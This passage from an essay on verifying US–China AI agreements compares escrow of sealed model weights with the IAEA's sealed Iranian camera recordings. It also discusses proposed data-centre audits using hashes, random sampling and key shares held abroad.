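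The United States and China could ask a neutral state's central bank to store the sealed drives while they set up a permanent depository. But a statute like Britain's would not necessarily protect the drives, because it covers a foreign central bank's property and the drives would belong to the developers. The host would need to grant immunity by treaty, as the Netherlands did. The central bank's staff could guard the drives, but the bank would need outside experts for the inspections because its staff probably couldn't test the models.

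## Keeping the material at home: Iran's sealed camera records

A neutral central bank can't guard a model that the United States or China refuses to let out of the country. Each side could instead keep its model at home, under seals that the other side's inspectors can check. The IAEA tried something similar with surveillance recordings in Iran. From February 2021, its cameras kept filming at Iranian nuclear sites, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the sanctions against it were lifted. There is no public sign that the agency ever saw them.

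### The bargain of February 2021

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon the limits a year later. In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered the government to suspend the extra inspections, and Iran set the suspension for 23 February 2021. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency might not be able to recover its knowledge of the programme later, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title.

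Two days before the deadline, Grossi reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" in Tehran. The joint statement on the IAEA's website says the agency would continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months, in a way compatible with the new Iranian law. The Arms Control Association reported that an annex listed the specific activities, but that the two sides did not publish it.

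Iran said in a separate statement, quoted by SpaceWar, that the IAEA would have no access to the data for three months. If the sanctions were "completely lifted" in that time, Iran would hand the data over. Otherwise, "the information will be deleted forever".

Iran was therefore both depositor and custodian, and the release of the footage depended largely on the United States, which wasn't a party to the understanding. The IAEA wanted to preserve "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what Iran had produced. Some of the cameras recorded workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If the 2015 deal came back into force, inspectors could compare the footage with the number of parts Iran declared.

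### From extension to removal

On 24 May 2021 Iran and the IAEA agreed to keep the equipment running and the data stored for another month. Four days later, according to the agency's September 2021 report in the same series, Iran wrote that the understanding had expired and that it had merely decided not to erase the data for up to a month. The agency believed Iran had made a commitment, while Iran treated the storage as its own choice. When the month ended, Iran didn't say whether it would continue, although officials indicated informally that the cameras were still recording.

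The cameras also needed maintenance. The IAEA's standard practice is to service equipment at least every three months if it doesn't regularly transmit data to Vienna. That limit passed around 24 August, and the inspectors still had no access. On 12 September, a day before the IAEA's board was due to meet, Iran agreed to let them service the equipment and replace the storage media. The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring* reprints the joint statement, under which the media would stay in Iran, sealed by both sides. Grossi called the arrangement "a stopgap" to allow time for diplomacy.

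By then some data had gone missing. After an incident on 23 June at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, which Iran blamed on Israel, Iran took down the IAEA's four cameras there. In September it showed them to inspectors, who found one destroyed and another badly damaged. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without looking at the contents. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. When asked whether the attack could explain the loss, Grossi replied, "We have doubts about that" (AFP, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*, 2021). Iran let the agency install new cameras in December, but the agency couldn't be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

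In April 2022 Iran's envoy to the IAEA said the agency would get no camera data until the 2015 deal was fully restored, as Press TV's *Iran envoy* (2022) reported. On 8 June Iran asked the IAEA to send inspectors to remove monitoring equipment that its ordinary safeguards agreement did not require. Over the next three days the inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems and stored them at the sites under the agency's seals. Grossi warned in the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) that the agency might still be able to use the data to check Iran's declarations, but only if the interruption lasted no longer than three to four weeks.

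### How the recordings lost their value

The interruption lasted about 11 months at the workshops in Isfahan, until Iran allowed new cameras there in May 2023, and it continued elsewhere. Later that year, Dawn's *IAEA says Iran has slowed down pace of uranium enrichment* reported that the agency had not had access to any of its camera data since February 2021.

The IAEA's assessments became more pessimistic. In its September 2022 report, the agency said that even complete and accurate recordings, together with all of Iran's own records, would leave "considerable challenges". In May 2023 it concluded that it could not re-establish continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It would need a new baseline, and it could not rule out that Iran had made far more than inspectors had seen. In its report of 31 May 2025, the agency repeated that it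 would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge.

Two weeks after that report, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined the campaign. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency reported in September 2025 that the attacks hit a building at the Tehran Research Center and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. Inspectors had stored cameras and their data at the Tehran centre and at two Isfahan workshops in June 2022, so the bombs may have destroyed some of the recordings. It isn't publicly known whether they did.

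The agency's access has remained poor. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In June, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) described a near-total loss of monitoring at Iranian nuclear sites.

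A sealed model would remain more useful than the footage did, which lost much of its value because nobody knew what the workshops had made after filming stopped. If inspectors returned to a sealed model after three years and its hash still matched, they would know that it was the file they had sealed. They wouldn't know what else the developer had trained in those years. To find out, they would need logs of the data centre's work, and a gap in those logs would do much the same damage as the gap in the Iranian recordings.

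### Why the IAEA's rights gave it no access

Iran is not known to have carried out its threat to erase the data, and in September 2022 the IAEA still described the recordings as under its seal. The arrangement failed to secure their release. The agency owned the cameras and had its seals on the storage media, but it needed Iran's cooperation to reach them, and the published terms included no deadline for an answer and no arbitrator.

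Stronger immunity wouldn't have solved this, because inviolability would only forbid Iranian officials to open the recordings. It wouldn't oblige them to let the recordings leave Iran or to admit the inspectors who wanted to watch them. A treaty for sealed models should therefore give inspectors an express right to enter and to examine the contents, and set dates for both.

The arrangement also postponed all disclosure until one political event. The cameras recorded for more than 15 months, but the agency had learned nothing from them when the diplomacy stalled. If it had viewed the footage monthly, it would at least have had the results of the earlier viewings. Iran would probably have refused monthly viewings, since it was withholding the data to put pressure on the United States, and in February 2021 the likely alternative to the arrangement was no recording at all. The arrangement was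 a reasonable stopgap, but a permanent escrow should not copy it.

In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. The broken seals were evidence of tampering, but they couldn't stop North Korea from extracting plutonium from the spent fuel stored there.

### Auditing AI inside the developer's data centre

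Several proposals for verifying AI agreements would leave the weights where they are. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system for rival states in which no confidential data leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. It would work in four steps:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic to and from the AI servers and compute signed hashes of it.
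2. The inspecting side receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the readable records.
3. The inspecting side later picks records at random, and the operator has to bring them into a secure room on the site.
4. Isolated computers in the room check the records, for instance by running the same work again, and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

The hashes stop the operator from rewriting a record after learning that the inspectors want it. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the records contain a violation, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every one, however large the data centre is. This assumes that the taps captured everything and that checking a record reveals any violation in it.

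An earlier idea, in MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper, was to rerun some of a data centre's work on "mutually trusted hardware", but the *Summary* warns that current chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Cankaya, who doubts that rivals will ever trust the same advanced chip, would instead have each side build its own small devices for the security-critical jobs, such as hashing and comparing, and cross-check the other's results. Physical inspection and guards would still be necessary.

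Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. One unsolved problem is how to tell whether a hash mismatch comes from cheating, faulty software or a stray cosmic ray. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all could let a cheat hide among the errors.

The same room could be used for escrow. The developer would load the sealed model, both sides would check its hash, and the inspectors would run their tests and leave with the results. MIRI's summary says in-person inspections of data centres could start almost immediately with current technology, but secure model evaluations need more research.

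### What stays legal at home, and what the inspectors lose

Because no drive crosses a border, the US developer needs no licence to ship its weights and the Chinese developer needs no approval to carry a secret file abroad. Nobody has to negotiate a headquarters agreement for a foreign vault. If Congress barred weights from leaving the United States for testing, as it barred chemical samples from leaving for analysis, testing at home would still be lawful. The Chinese model could also run on chips already in China, so the depository wouldn't have to buy American ones for it.

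Several legal problems remain, mostly to do with the inspectors:

- A Chinese inspector who reads American weights in California receives an export under US rules. The secure room avoids this only if the inspector sees nothing beyond the agreed results. If the Commerce Department had restricted the model, as it did with two models in June 2026, even putting questions to it might need a licence.
- China's Data Security Law requires approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign enforcement agency. Test results could count as such data.
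- If either model is classified, foreign inspectors need authorisation to examine it wherever it is.
- The Americans would have to bring their own devices into China. These would probably contain encryption, so they might need an American export licence and Chinese permission to enter.
- Inspectors would need immunity in both countries. Otherwise the local police could arrest one for doing the job.

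The main loss is protection against a refusal. Cankaya assumes a "covert adversary", a state that wants to cheat unnoticed. Such a state is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If it disconnected the taps, the hashes would stop and the other side would know at once. But Iran told the IAEA in writing that the cameras would come down. Detection does little to deter a state that is willing to refuse openly and accept the consequences.

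When a state keeps the material at home, the government that would be embarrassed by an inspection also controls the police who guard the site. A foreign vault depends on its host state too, but that state is not the depositor.

### Weights at home, hashes and keys abroad

A mixed design would keep the encrypted weights at home and send something much smaller to a neutral depository. The sealing would have to happen in the secure room. Both sides would first check that the file was the model in use, for example by running the same prompts through the file's model and the deployed one and comparing the answers. They would then hash the readable weights, encrypt them with a new key, hash the encrypted file and put both sides' seals on the drive.

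The hashes would go abroad that day, so that inspectors could detect a substitution later.

The depository could also check from abroad that the encrypted file still exists. During the sealing, the inspectors' device would choose 520 secret random numbers, enough for one a week for ten years. It would combine each number with the whole encrypted file and hash the result. The list of numbers and hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 33 kilobytes, too little to smuggle out more than a tiny fraction of the model. Each week the depository would send one number to the site and compare the reply with the hash on its list. The site couldn't produce the right reply without the file. Hashing the 2-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes at a reading speed of one gigabyte a second.

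Keeping key shares abroad mainly prevents a thief, or an inspector acting without permission, from reading the sealed copy on the drive. It doesn't guarantee inspectors access, because they need both the drive and enough shares to decrypt it. If all the shares are abroad, the developer can no longer withhold the key, but its government can still withhold the drive. The developer can also keep using the model, since it has its own readable copy. Sending the shares abroad also means the developer has to deal with the American rules on exporting keys.

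The shares would matter more if the parties agreed to retire a model. The developer would delete its readable copies and keep only the encrypted one, so that its government couldn't revive the model without the foreign holders of the shares. The developer would then have a reason to look after the file. But inspectors can't prove that a developer has deleted every readable copy, and one forgotten backup would make the shares irrelevant.

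### If the encrypted file is destroyed

A key is a random number that contains no information about the model, so shares of the key are useless once the last encrypted copy of the model is gone. Even if five honest holders in five neutral states combined their shares, they could not recover the model.

If a fire destroyed the drive, the developer could offer its working copy, and the depository could use a hash of the readable weights to confirm that it was the same model. The parties would need to have deposited that hash beforehand, because a hash of the encrypted file couldn't directly identify a readable copy.

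| Held abroad | Main legal obstacle | Use if the home state refuses access | Use if the encrypted file is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes | Approval, if the model is classified | Can identify any other copy | The same, with a hash of the readable weights |
| Key shares | US rules on keys, secrecy approval | None | None |
| Results of past inspections | Approval to share them | Remain available | Remain available |
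| A second encrypted copy | All the export and secrecy laws | Can replace the first, with enough key shares | Can replace the first, with enough key shares |

Only the second encrypted copy, held abroad, lets inspectors examine the model again without the home state's help, but it is subject to every law that the mixed design was meant to avoid. A second copy elsewhere in the same country would protect against fire, but the government could still block access to it.

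Regular inspections are the best substitute. If inspectors tested the model every three months and took their results home, a refusal would block the next test, but they would still have the earlier findings. The treaty could also penalize refusal by requiring something else to be held abroad, such as the forfeitable money or chips that Patell and Guest propose. The depository would certify that the weekly reply had failed or that the inspectors had been turned away, and after a short period for repairs the custodian would pay the other side. The money wouldn't recover the model, and a government with enough to hide might choose to forfeit it.
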